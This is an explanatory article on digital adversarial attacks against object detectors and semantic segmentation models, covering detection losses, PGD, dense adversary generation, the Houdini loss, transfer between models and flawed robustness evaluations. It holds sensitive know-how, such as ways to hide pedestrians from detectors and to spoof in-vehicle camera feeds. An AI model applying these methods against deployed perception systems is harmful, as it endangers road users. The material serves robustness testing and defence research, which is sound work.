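# Digital adversarial attacks on object detection and semantic segmentation

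## What detectors and segmentation models output, and what an attacker can change

An object detector returns a set of rectangles, each with a class name such as "car" and a confidence score. A semantic segmentation model assigns a class, such as road, pavement or pedestrian, to every pixel in the image. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the image that causes a wrong output. A digital attacker edits the pixel values directly, usually by amounts too small for a person to notice. The change added to those values is called the perturbation.

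Adversarial attacks are best known from image classifiers, which give one label per image. Detectors and segmentation models make thousands of predictions per image, and one perturbation has to change many of them at once. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017) uses the term "recognition target" for what each prediction applies to, which is a pixel in segmentation and a candidate box in detection.

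### A class score for every pixel

Shelhamer, Long and Darrell (2016) showed how to turn an image classifier into a segmentation model in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*. A classifier's last layers reduce the image to a single list of class scores. The authors rewrote those layers as convolutions, filters that slide across the image, so that the network produces a coarse grid of score lists. Another layer enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Their main dataset, PASCAL VOC, has 20 object classes plus background, so each pixel gets 21 scores. The model labels each pixel with its highest-scoring class, which means 250,000 decisions for a 500×500 image.

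The training loss is the sum of the classification errors at all pixels, weighted equally. An attacker can reuse this loss unchanged, and one backward pass through the network gives the effect of every input value on the total error. But the labels of nearby pixels depend on overlapping parts of the input. In one of Shelhamer and colleagues' networks, each output depends on a square of input 404 pixels wide, so a change that flips one pixel's label also affects labels up to about 200 pixels away and may make some of them harder to flip.

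### One image through a two-stage detector

Faster R-CNN (Ren et al., 2015) and YOLOv3 remain the detectors that attack papers test most often.

1. A convolutional network, the backbone, reduces the image to a grid of features with about 60×40 positions. Each position holds numbers that describe the part of the image around it.
2. At every position the region proposal network considers nine anchors, which are reference boxes in three sizes and three shapes. That gives roughly 20,000 anchors. Each one receives an objectness score (does this box contain any object at all?) and four numbers that shift and stretch it. The horizontal shift, for instance, is $t_x = (x - x_a)/w_a$, where $x_a$ and $w_a$ are the anchor's centre and width.
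3. Many of these boxes cover the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats with the next. About 2,000 region proposals survive, and at test time the best 300 go forward.
4. The second stage takes the features inside each proposal, scores every class plus background, and adjusts the box once more.
5. A last round of NMS, class by class, removes the remaining duplicates.

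An attacker can therefore make the detector miss a pedestrian in several ways. The correct proposal can rank below the top 300, the second stage can score it as background, or a less accurate box with a higher score can suppress it in NMS.

One-stage detectors skip the proposals. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first YOLO, which divides the image into a 7×7 grid. Each cell predicts two boxes, for 98 in total, and one set of class probabilities. Each box has a confidence score, which represents the probability that the box contains an object multiplied by how well the box fits it. The detector multiplies this confidence by the class probability to get the final score, so an attacker who reduces the confidence to zero removes the detection, however high the class probability is.

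Anchor-free detectors also drop the reference boxes. In FCOS, which *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) summarises, each location on the feature grid predicts class scores and its distances to the four sides of the box. It also predicts a "centre-ness" value between 0 and 1, which lowers the scores of boxes predicted from the edge of an object before NMS.

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detection transformer that outputs a fixed number of predictions, many more than a typical image has objects, so most of them are "no object". Training matches each true object to exactly one prediction and penalizes any other prediction of an object. This teaches the model to avoid duplicates, and it needs neither anchors nor NMS.

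It is now harder to predict whether a detector will use NMS. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most convolutional detectors still rely on it, but that their own detector has a default output head that works without NMS and an optional dense head that uses it. An attack aimed at NMS has nothing to act on when the default head is running, so it helps to know which head is in use before choosing an attack.

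### The three parts of a detection loss

Detectors train on a weighted sum of three errors, and most attacks start by picking one of them to push. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, write them as follows. The classification loss measures wrong class labels:

$$L_{cls} = -\sum_{i \in O} \sum_{c=1}^{C} y_i^{(c)} \log \hat{p}_i^{(c)}$$

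Here $O$ is the set of candidate boxes that match a real object, $C$ is the number of classes, $y_i^{(c)}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{p}_i^{(c)}$ is the predicted probability. The localisation loss measures errors in the box's centre, width and height:

$$L_{loc} = \sum_{i \in O} \sum_{j \in \{x,y,w,h\}} \mathrm{SmoothL1}\left(b_i^{(j)} - \hat{b}_i^{(j)}\right)$$

SmoothL1 of a difference $z$ is $0.5z^2$ when $|z|<1$ and $|z|-0.5$ otherwise, so large errors do not swamp the sum. The objectness loss covers all $N$ candidate boxes, with $o_i$ equal to 1 where there is an object and 0 where there is none:

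$$L_{obj} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[o_i \log \hat{o}_i + (1-o_i)\log(1-\hat{o}_i)\right]$$

In this form, the first two losses have no term for an empty stretch of road, so an attacker who wants a phantom car there has to use the objectness loss. Some boxes count in none of the losses. Ren and colleagues match an anchor to a true box when their overlap is above 0.7 or when no other anchor overlaps that box more. They treat the remaining anchors as background if their overlap is below 0.3 and ignore the rest. DETR uses a "no object" class instead of a separate objectness term.

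### Scoring the output

Overlap in these rules means intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose the true box is 100×100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right. They share 80×100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. With a shift of 40 pixels, it falls to 6,000/14,000, or 0.43.

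For segmentation the usual score is mIoU, which computes IoU for each class over the pixels and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{mIoU} = \frac{1}{n_{cl}} \sum_i \frac{n_{ii}}{t_i + \sum_j n_{ji} - n_{ii}}$$

In this formula $n_{ij}$ is the number of pixels of class $i$ that the model labels as class $j$, $t_i$ is the number of pixels of class $i$, and $n_{cl}$ is the number of classes. Simple pixel accuracy can stay high even when a model misses every object, if most pixels are background. About three quarters of the pixels in the PASCAL training labels of Shelhamer and colleagues are background. An attack that made the model label every pixel as background would leave pixel accuracy near 75%, while mIoU over the 21 classes would drop below 4%.

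Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP). A prediction counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a true box passes a threshold. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Average precision summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall as one number per class, and mAP is the mean over classes.

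Papers do not agree on the threshold. Winter and colleagues describe 0.5 as the general choice, whereas Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, define mAP as an average over several thresholds. The box that is 20 pixels off passes at 0.5 and fails at 0.7. An attack that nudges every box by that much would leave the first kind of mAP untouched and lower the second, so a drop in mAP means little until one knows which kind it is. (Newer measures separate errors of position from errors of class.)

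### Perturbations, budgets and PGD

The model receives $x + \delta$, where $x$ is the clean image and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The most common limit caps the change to any single value at a budget $\epsilon$, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. A budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by at most 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. An attacker may change every value under this limit, and a colour image of 1000×600 pixels has 1.8 million of them. Other limits cap the number of altered pixels (L0) or the square root of the summed squared changes (L2).

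Stated budgets need checking because attacks compared at the same $\epsilon$ may not be held to the same limit. Winter and colleagues found that one attack uses $\epsilon$ as a strict bound on the finished image, another applies it only to each step, and a third, run with $\epsilon = 5$, produced changes of up to 7.

The standard method for spending the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied in detail:

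$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the image, for a model with weights $\theta$ and correct output $y$. The attacker uses only the gradient's sign, moving every pixel value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then clips the result to the allowed set $S$ around the original image. If each value can change by at most $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 2/255$, a value that keeps moving in the same direction reaches the limit after four steps. To force a chosen wrong answer, the attacker replaces $y$ with that answer and lowers the loss instead. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step with $\alpha = \epsilon$.

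Mądry and colleagues tested how reliably PGD finds the worst case by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. But they tested classifiers that assign one label to each handwritten digit or small photograph, so the result is little help in choosing which loss to maximise when attacking a detector. A poor choice can make a weak model look robust.

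### What the attacker knows

PGD needs the model's gradient, so it requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's architecture and weights. Developers who test a model in-house normally have this access, and anyone who deploys a published model unchanged can reasonably assume that an attacker has it too. A black-box attacker has neither weights nor gradients, and can only send images and observe the predictions, or compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers. Surveys also describe grey-box access, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

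Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. An attacker can instead compute a single pattern, called a universal perturbation, on a set of training images and add it to any new image. It is generally less effective but takes almost no computation to apply.

### What can go wrong

Nguyen and colleagues separate attacks on integrity, which make the output wrong, from attacks on availability, which delay it. The table lists the outcomes for detectors and the usual way to cause each.

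| Outcome | What happens to the output | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | Real objects lose their boxes | Lower objectness or class confidence |
| Fabrication | Boxes appear where there is no object | Raise objectness or class confidence |
| Mislabelling | The box stays, its class changes | Raise the score of a wrong class |
| Shifted boxes | The class stays, the box moves or changes size | Attack the box coordinates, or promote badly placed candidates |
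| General failure | Any mixture of the above | Raise the whole training loss |
| Slower processing | Each image takes longer | Flood NMS with candidate boxes |

*TOG* (2020), a family of attacks on real-time detectors, illustrates the first three. One perturbation makes YOLOv3 output no boxes, another makes it output many confident false boxes, and a third makes it label a stop sign as an umbrella. The right measure of success depends on the attacker's goal. A test of whether pedestrians can be hidden should count missed pedestrians, because a detector can invent fifty cars and still find every pedestrian. Segmentation models don't output boxes, so the attacker tries either to make as many pixels as possible wrong or to change the predicted labels in a chosen region.

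### When an attacker can edit the pixels

These attacks require the ability to alter the image after the camera has taken it. The simplest case is a service that accepts uploads, where the attacker controls the file. The service may still resize or recompress the image before the model receives it, and Winter and colleagues note that JPEG compression can accidentally weaken a perturbation but is not a full defence. Anyone with write access to an image archive can also alter the images stored there.

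Altering a live video feed takes more effort. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) describes a working prototype that sits between a car's camera and its driver-assistance system. The tool briefly halts the camera's transmission, sends packets with a prepared frame, and switches the camera back on. The detector found the stop sign in the false frame, and the system ordered the vehicle to stop. The sign was in plain view, so the experiment is evidence that an attacker can access the feed, but it did not test small perturbations. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) assumes an intruder in a similar position, either on the computer near the camera or in the stream. The attack runs its own detector on each frame to locate the targets and alters only those regions. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification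 Systems* (2018) adds malware on the receiving system as another means of access.

Many attacks are too slow for live video. Traffic monitoring needs at least 10 frames per second, according to Nguyen and colleagues. In an earlier timing study they cite, several iterative attacks took between one and more than ten minutes, while the fastest methods needed at most 0.05 seconds per image. Hardware has improved since, but an attacker targeting a live feed still has reason to prefer a universal perturbation or a trained generator to a long PGD run.

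An attacker can use a printed patch without access to the system, by putting it on a wall, a shirt or a road sign where the camera will capture it. The pattern has to keep working as light, distance and viewing angle change, and it can use only colours that a printer can reproduce. A patch covers a small area but can change it as strongly as the attacker likes, whereas a digital perturbation usually makes faint changes across the whole image.

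## Attacking thousands of outputs at once with dense adversary generation

An attack on an image classifier can stop as soon as one wrong class has the highest score. For a segmentation model, the attacker needs a single perturbation that gives a wrong class the highest score at every pixel. Dense adversary generation (DAG), from 2017, is the best-known early attack designed for this problem, and later papers still use it as a baseline.

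### One image, two million constraints

Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, write the search for the smallest successful perturbation as

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_k f(x+\delta)_{k,i} \neq y_i, \quad i = 1, \dots, d$$

where $f(x+\delta)_{k,i}$ is the score of class $k$ at pixel $i$, $y_i$ is the true label and $d$ is the number of pixels. The perturbed values must also stay within the valid range. For a classifier, $d$ is 1. For Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes with images of 2048×1024 pixels, it is more than 2 million.

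Some attacks on classifiers cannot handle the number of constraints in a segmentation attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack, for instance, adds a penalty for failing to change the label and finds the penalty's weight by binary search, which works for one constraint but not for two million. Attacking segmentation models also takes more computation. Rony and colleagues needed about 22 GiB of memory to compute one gradient for a full-size image on one network. According to them, a modern attack takes tens or hundreds of seconds per image on larger segmentation models, compared with a few seconds at most on a classifier.

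An attack changes the predicted class of some pixels long before others. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has no upper limit, so an attack that maximises its sum over all pixels can keep raising the loss on pixels that are already misclassified while the rest stay correct. DAG avoids this by dropping each pixel from its loss once the pixel is misclassified. Later attacks change the pixels' weights in the loss instead.

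Success is also a matter of degree. Rony and colleagues count an attack as successful when at least 99% of the labelled pixels are misclassified, and they admit that any threshold is arbitrary. An attacker who wants to hide one pedestrian needs far fewer misclassified pixels, so a tester should choose the threshold to suit the goal.

The shared perturbation also helps the defender. Suppose one perturbation changes the prediction at pixel A and a different one changes the prediction at pixel B. A test that examines each pixel separately counts both as vulnerable, even if no single perturbation changes both. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, therefore prove a lower bound on how many predictions across the whole output stay correct when the attacker can use only one perturbation.

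### The usual scores have no useful gradient

A model's mIoU depends on its final labels. A tiny change to the image shifts the class scores at many pixels but usually changes no label, so mIoU stays the same and its gradient is zero. When a label does flip, mIoU jumps. A detector's mAP behaves in the same way, because it changes only when a box crosses a threshold or moves up or down the ranking. Attackers therefore maximise something smoother, usually the training loss, and hope that the score falls with it. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, point out that nothing guarantees this for segmentation. They propose another loss:

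$$\bar{\ell}_H = P_{\gamma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\left[g(x,y) - g(x,\hat{y}) < \gamma\right] \cdot \ell(\hat{y}, y)$$

Here $g(x,y)$ is the model's score for the correct output, $g(x,\hat{y})$ is its score for the output it predicts, and $\gamma$ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. The last factor, $\ell$, is the error the attacker really cares about, such as 1 minus the IoU. The probability is smooth and never exceeds 1, so the Houdini loss is never larger than the real error, and it approaches the real error as the model becomes more confident in a wrong output. Its derivative with respect to $g(x,\hat{y})$ is

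$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \, e^{-(g(x,y) - g(x,\hat{y}))^2/2} \, \ell(\hat{y}, y)$$

and the derivative with respect to $g(x,y)$ is the same with a minus sign. The exponential is largest when the two scores are nearly tied. A difference of 3 reduces it to about 1% of its maximum. Where the model is still correct, $\hat{y}$ equals $y$ and the error is zero, so the attacker has to substitute another label, for example the one with the second-highest score.

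The real error enters this gradient only as a multiplier. If the same multiplier applies to a whole segmentation map, it has no effect on PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign. Any advantage over lowering the margin between two scores must then come from weighting pixels differently.

In practice, Houdini did help. Cisse and colleagues halved a segmentation network's mIoU on Cityscapes with a root-mean-square change of 0.0026, while attacking the training loss required 0.0037. When they forced a chosen segmentation and let the attack run to the end, the two losses required nearly the same change (0.0392 for Houdini and 0.0389 for the training loss). *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (Mao, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports a separate test on a Cityscapes model with a budget of 4/255. In that test, 100 steps of PGD on the training loss reduced mIoU from 48.58% to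 10.15%, and 100 steps of Houdini reduced it to 5.04%, so testing with PGD alone would have given about twice the remaining mIoU.

### How much do the gradients cancel?

If two pixels need the image to change in opposite directions, their gradients partly cancel when the attacker adds them up. Mao and colleagues turned this into a theorem by treating each output pixel as a separate task. They average the loss over $M$ tasks and consider a very small perturbation with a limit on its L2 size. The largest possible rise in the loss is then roughly that limit multiplied by the length of the average gradient, $R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i r_i$, where $r_i$ is the gradient for task $i$. Squaring the length gives

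$$\mathbb{E}\|R\|_2^2 = \frac{1}{M^2}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{E}\|r_i\|^2 + 2\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \mathbb{E}[r_i \cdot r_j]\right)$$

If the gradients average to zero and all have the same typical size, the model's vulnerability $V$ follows from $M$ and from $\bar{\rho}$, the average correlation between the gradients of two different tasks:

$$V \propto \sqrt{\frac{1 + (M-1)\bar{\rho}}{M}}$$

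For independent tasks, $\bar{\rho}$ is zero, which leaves $1/\sqrt{M}$. By this measure, a map of 250,000 independent pixels would be 500 times harder to attack than a single pixel.

Real pixels are far from independent, so the expression levels off at $\sqrt{\bar{\rho}}$ as $M$ grows. With $\bar{\rho} = 0.1$, attacking all 250,000 pixels would be only about three times harder than attacking one.

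Mao and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this. They attacked only random sets of output pixels in a trained Cityscapes model and averaged the results over 20 selections. With larger sets, the gradients were smaller on average and the model kept more of its accuracy on those pixels under FGSM and PGD. Most of the gain came while the sets were small and the pixels far apart, and it slowed once the sets included many neighbouring pixels.

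The theorem has gaps, however. Mao and colleagues justify the zero average by saying that training has converged, but convergence makes the loss flat with respect to the model's weights, not necessarily with respect to the image. The theorem also covers only one tiny step, whereas an iterative attack recomputes the gradient at every step and can change which pixels it works on.

They went on to argue that training a model on extra tasks, such as estimating depth, makes it more robust, but the gains for segmentation on Cityscapes were small. Adding depth estimation and image reconstruction raised mIoU under an attack on all tasks from 15.75% to 16.36%. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, tried 935 combinations of tasks on indoor scenes. They confirmed the benefit for perturbations with an L2 limit, but found it unreliable under an L-infinity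 limit, which is the usual one for these attacks, as well as for budgets above 4/255 and for larger networks. Robustness depended more on how easy each added task was to attack than on how many tasks were added.

One of their experiments shows how a weak attack can create this kind of apparent robustness. Adjusting the training weights of segmentation and depth estimation reduced the relative rise in segmentation error under PGD from 0.86 to 0.52. Under Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size as it runs, the corresponding figures were 0.91 and 0.92. A new attack that rebalanced the tasks at every step also removed the benefit.

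Rony and colleagues give the best reason not to rely on the number of pixels for protection. Conflicting gradients can defeat a simple attack, but a better one can still succeed. Rony and colleagues' attack, ALMA prox, made the widely used model DeepLabV3+ misclassify at least 99% of pixels in Cityscapes images. The largest change to any pixel value was 0.24/255 in the median image.

### How dense adversary generation works

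Xie and colleagues introduced DAG in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. It works on a list of recognition targets (pixels or candidate boxes), $t_1, \dots, t_N$. Target $t_n$ has the true label $l_n$, and the attacker gives it a wrong label $l'_n$. The attack lowers the sum

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[f_{l_n}(X, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(X, t_n)\right]$$

where $f_c(X, t_n)$ is the score of class $c$ for that target in image $X$, before the model converts scores to probabilities. Each term is a margin, the lead of the true class over the assigned wrong one.

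1. **Choose the wrong labels.** For each image, the attacker randomly permutes the classes so that none stays in its place. If "dog" goes to "train", every dog pixel gets the label "train", so neighbouring pixels on the same dog share a goal.
2. **Find the active set.** These are the targets that the model still labels correctly. A target leaves the set as soon as any wrong class wins, even if it isn't the assigned one, and returns if a later step restores its true label.
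3. **Add up the gradients of the active targets.** With $\mathcal{T}_m$ as the active set at step $m$, this gives
$$r_m = \sum_{t_n \in \mathcal{T}_m} \left[\nabla_X f_{l'_n}(X_m, t_n) - \nabla_X f_{l_n}(X_m, t_n)\right]$$
4. **Scale the sum** so that its largest entry is $\gamma = 0.5$, which is half a step on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file:
$$r'_m = \frac{\gamma}{\|r_m\|_\infty} \, r_m$$
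5. **Add $r'_m$ to the image and repeat.** The attack stops when the active set is empty, or after 200 steps for segmentation and 150 for detection.

The final perturbation is the sum of all the steps, and the attacker clips the finished image to the range 0–255. At each step, DAG changes each pixel value in proportion to its gradient, so only the values with the largest gradient move by the full 0.5, whereas PGD moves every value by the same amount.

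A small example shows what the active set does. The image has only two values, and the model has three targets with margins of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.2. The directions that lower these margins are (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (0, 1), and they stay the same. A perturbation lowers each margin by its dot product with that target's direction.

All three targets are active at the start, so the sum is (1.5, 2). Scaling its largest entry to 0.5 gives a step of (0.375, 0.5). This step flips no targets, so the second step is the same. The second step flips the first two targets, so only the third contributes to the last step, (0, 0.5).

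| After step | Total perturbation | Margin 1 | Margin 2 | Margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 | (0.375, 0.5) | 0.025 | 0.3125 | 0.7 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1.0) | −0.35 | −0.375 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (0.75, 1.5) | −0.35 | −0.875 | −0.3 |

If the first two targets had stayed in the sum, the third step would also have added 0.375 to the first value for no benefit. But even in this example, DAG does not find the smallest perturbation, since the change (0.41, 1.21) also flips all three targets and its largest entry is 1.21 instead of DAG's 1.5.

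In the same example, the second and third targets would conflict if the third direction were (0, −1). The sum at the start would be (1.5, 0), and the first step would leave the third margin at 1.2. DAG would work on the third target alone only after the others had flipped, and lowering the second value would then raise the second target's margin again.

### Why a detector needs more proposals

A detector's region proposals depend on the image, whereas the set of pixels that a segmentation network classifies is fixed. In Faster R-CNN, a perturbation that makes the second stage misclassify every original proposal may also cause the first stage to propose slightly different boxes, which the detector may classify correctly.

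Xie and colleagues therefore raised the IoU threshold for first-stage NMS from the usual 0.70 to 0.90, which kept about 3,000 proposals per image to attack instead of 300. Most plausible object boxes were then only a few pixels away from a proposal that the attack had considered, so a new proposal would probably be mislabeled too. Raising the threshold lowered the mAP after the attack, but the attack needed more steps.

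Of the 3,000 proposals, the attack targeted only those that had an IoU above 0.1 with a real object and for which the detector gave that object's class a confidence above 0.1. It did not target the first stage's own scores, whereas later attacks target the proposal network directly.

Xie and colleagues argue that detectors are harder to attack than segmentation models because an image contains far more possible boxes than pixels. Their step counts support this only with the smaller backbones, where the attack took an average of 47 steps for the detector and 32 for the segmentation model. With the larger VGG backbone, it took 41 for the detector and 54 for the segmentation model.

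### The 2017 results

The segmentation tests used 736 PASCAL VOC images and the fully convolutional networks (FCN) of Shelhamer and colleagues. The detection tests used 4,952 images and Faster R-CNN (FR). "Alex", "ZF" and "VGG" are backbones, and "07" and "0712" refer to the years of the PASCAL training data.

| Model | Score | Clean image | With DAG | With shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
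| FCN-Alex | mIoU | 48.04 | 3.98 | 48.04 |
| FCN-VGG | mIoU | 65.49 | 4.09 | 65.47 |
| FR-ZF-07 | mAP | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
| FR-VGG-07 | mAP | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
| FR-VGG-0712 | mAP | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |

For the last column, Xie and colleagues randomly permuted the rows and columns of each perturbation, which keeps its values but destroys its pattern. The models lost almost no accuracy, so the damage comes from the pattern and not from noise of that strength. Anyone testing a model can repeat this control with little effort.

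The changes were small on average. The root-mean-square colour change per pixel was 0.0029 for FCN-VGG and 0.0017 for FR-VGG-0712 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both are less than one step between colour values in an ordinary image file. Individual pixels could still have changed much more.

The FCN scores of about 4% are IoUs averaged over PASCAL's 21 classes, so they do not mean that 96% of pixels were wrong. To simplify the code, Xie and colleagues did not attack targets whose true label was "background". An IoU of 86% for background and zero for every other class would also give about 4.09%.

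DAG can also make a segmentation model output a chosen picture. Xie and colleagues used it to produce circles, stripes and squares. They also computed one perturbation on FCN-Alex and another on FCN-VGG, and added them together. The combined perturbation made FCN-Alex output "ICCV" and FCN-VGG output "2017".

### Transfer to other models

Following the same idea, they tested whether a perturbation computed on one model would work on another. The table gives mIoU for segmentation models, including DeepLab, and mAP for detectors, including R-FCN. FCN-VGG* has the same architecture as FCN-VGG but a different training set.

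| Computed on | Tested on | Clean image | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FR-ZF-07 | FR-ZF-0712 | 61.07 | 22.15 |
| FR-VGG-07 | FR-VGG-0712 | 72.07 | 48.05 |
| FCN-VGG | FCN-VGG* | 67.09 | 16.36 |
| FR-ZF-07 | FR-VGG-07 | 69.14 | 66.01 |
| FR-ZF-07 | R-FCN, ResNet-101 backbone | 78.06 | 75.87 |
| FCN-VGG | DeepLab, VGG backbone | 70.72 | 45.16 |
| FCN-VGG | DeepLab, ResNet-101 backbone | 76.11 | 73.98 |

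Perturbations transferred well between models with the same architecture and mostly poorly otherwise. Shared training images could explain part of the strong transfer, since the "0712" data include the "07" data. But when Xie and colleagues trained two ZF detectors on separate images, perturbations from one still reduced the other's mAP from 56.03% to 25.40%.

Perturbations transferred better between networks that shared a backbone than between networks that shared a task. On a smaller set of 687 images, perturbations from FCN-VGG, a segmentation model, lowered the mAP of the detector FR-VGG-07 from 68.88% to 56.33%. Perturbations from FR-ZF-07, a detector with a different backbone, lowered it only to 66.63%.

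Adding perturbations together made them more effective against a model that was not used to create them. On 110 images, the sum of perturbations from two detectors and two segmentation models reduced the mAP of R-FCN with a ResNet-101 backbone from 80.20% to 64.52%. The best of the four alone reduced it to 73.86%. The comparison favours the sum because the sum changes the image more, and Xie and colleagues did not hold the perturbations to the same size limit. These tests suggest that an attacker without access to a model should first find out its backbone, but all the models tested are now old.

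### Larger changes than necessary

DAG sets no limit on the total size of its perturbation. It keeps adding steps until the targets' predicted labels change or it reaches its step limit, so the attacker learns the perturbation's size only at the end. In principle, 200 steps of 0.5 could change a pixel value by 100 on the 0–255 scale. Mao and colleagues compared attacks at fixed perturbation budgets, so they left DAG out of their tests.

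Rony and colleagues measured how much DAG overshoots. They ran it until at least 99% of pixels were wrong, the same stopping point as in Xie and colleagues' released code, because on a dataset like Cityscapes the last few pixels rarely flip even after hundreds of steps. They recorded the largest change to any pixel value and compared it with the result from ALMA prox, an attack that tries to minimize that change. The table gives medians in units of 1/255.

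| Model and dataset | DAG | ALMA prox |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, PASCAL VOC | 5.69 | 0.32 |
| DeepLabV3+, Cityscapes | 6.30 | 0.24 |
| SegFormer (a transformer), Cityscapes | 8.83 | 0.33 |
| DeepLabV3 with adversarial training, Cityscapes | 16.99 | 0.81 |

The last row matters most for judging a defence. When tested with DAG, the adversarially trained model appears to withstand changes of up to about 17/255 on a typical image, but a better attack fools it with less than 1/255. On the ordinary DeepLabV3+ model, DAG with a limit of 8/255 succeeded on only about 75% of Cityscapes images, so a tester relying on it would have judged the model robust on the other quarter. ALMA prox succeeded on all the images with changes of less than 0.55/255.

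A perturbation of 0.24/255 would disappear if the full-size Cityscapes image were saved as an ordinary 8-bit file, because saving rounds away any change smaller than half a step of 1/255. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that none of the attacks they compared produces a valid 8-bit image. Their figures still measure how close the model is to failing, but an attacker who has to upload a file must change some values by at least 1/255.

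DAG still did better than a direct adaptation of PGD. When Rony and colleagues ran PGD on the cross-entropy loss and searched for the smallest budget that worked, it failed on more than half of the Cityscapes images for DeepLabV3+. The active set doesn't fully explain DAG's advantage, because switching PGD to a loss based on score margins lowered its median budget to 17.75/255. PGD beat DAG when the goal was a specific segmentation, with a median of 3.49/255 against DAG's 11.34/255. DAG also needed little computation, averaging about 63 passes through the model against 500 for ALMA prox.

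DAG's attack on detectors is narrower than the mAP figures suggest. It targets only the class scores of proposals that overlap a real object. It isn't designed to move a box, lower its objectness or create a phantom object, so an attacker with one of those goals has to target other parts of the detector's output. Attacking a detector without region proposals also requires a different list of targets.

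## Flipping every pixel of a segmentation within a fixed budget

DAG does not let the attacker set the perturbation's size in advance. In most robustness tests, the tester instead fixes a budget, such as 8/255, and measures how many pixels the model still labels correctly. Early tests of this kind used attacks too weak to support their finding that segmentation models were fairly robust.

### The early results

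In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) tested eight segmentation architectures at budgets from 0.25/255 to 32/255. Their attacks used cross-entropy, either in a single step (FGSM) or iteratively. The number of iterations depended on the budget, with only two at 1/255 and ten at 8/255. A version of DeepLab v2 that processes the image at three scales kept 21.5% of its clean IoU after the iterative attack at 8/255. Arnab and colleagues then suggested which models to prefer in safety-critical systems.

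They compared segmentation models with each other, not with classifiers. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) nevertheless write in *TsallisPGD* that this work led to a mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) describe a narrower belief, that segmentation models were safe from attackers without access to the weights because perturbations had transferred poorly between image scales and architectures.

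One of the early results should have raised doubts. On Cityscapes, at large budgets, the single-step attack did more damage than the iterative one. An iterative attack can search many more images within the same budget, so a worse result suggests that it was aiming at the wrong thing or stopping too soon. (It was also trying to produce the least likely class at each pixel, which is harder than producing any wrong class.)

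Rony and colleagues later reduced the mIoU of DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes to 2.1% with changes of at most 0.55/255. They contrast this with the mIoU of about 50% that Arnab and colleagues reported at 1/255. The models were different, so the attack may not explain the whole gap, but the number of steps alone can make a large difference. When Gu and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained PSPNet, another segmentation model, on Cityscapes with ordinary PGD, its mIoU was 28.79% after 10 steps and 3.95% after 100.

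### Why cross-entropy is a poor guide

For a pixel with true class $y$, cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives that class. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, bound the size of its gradient with respect to the pixel's class scores $u$, for $K$ classes:

$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \le \|\nabla_u L_{CE}\|_2^2 \le (1-p_y)^2 + (1-p_y)$$

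Both bounds grow as $p_y$ falls, so the largest gradients come from the pixels that the model already gets most badly wrong.

With two classes the lower bound is exact, and the gradient's length is proportional to $1-p_y$. Suppose pixel A has a true-class probability of 0.9 and pixel B has one of 0.01. The attacker still has to flip A but not B, which is already wrong. Yet B's gradient is 9.9 times as long as A's, because $1-p_y$ is 0.99 for B and 0.1 for A. If raising some value in the image would increase A's loss but lowering it would increase B's, and that value affects both pixels' scores equally, PGD will lower it.

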